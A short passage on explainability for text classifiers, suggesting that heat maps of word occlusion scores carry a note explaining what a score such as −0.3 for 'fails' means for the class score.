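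One modest way to make word scores suit users better would be to explain what each score means for the classifier's output. An occlusion score of −0.3 for "fails" means that the class score would rise by 0.3 if the word's embedding were set to zero. A note saying this beside the heat map would make users less likely to read the score as the word's general sentiment, and they could check the score by running the classifier again with that embedding set to zero.
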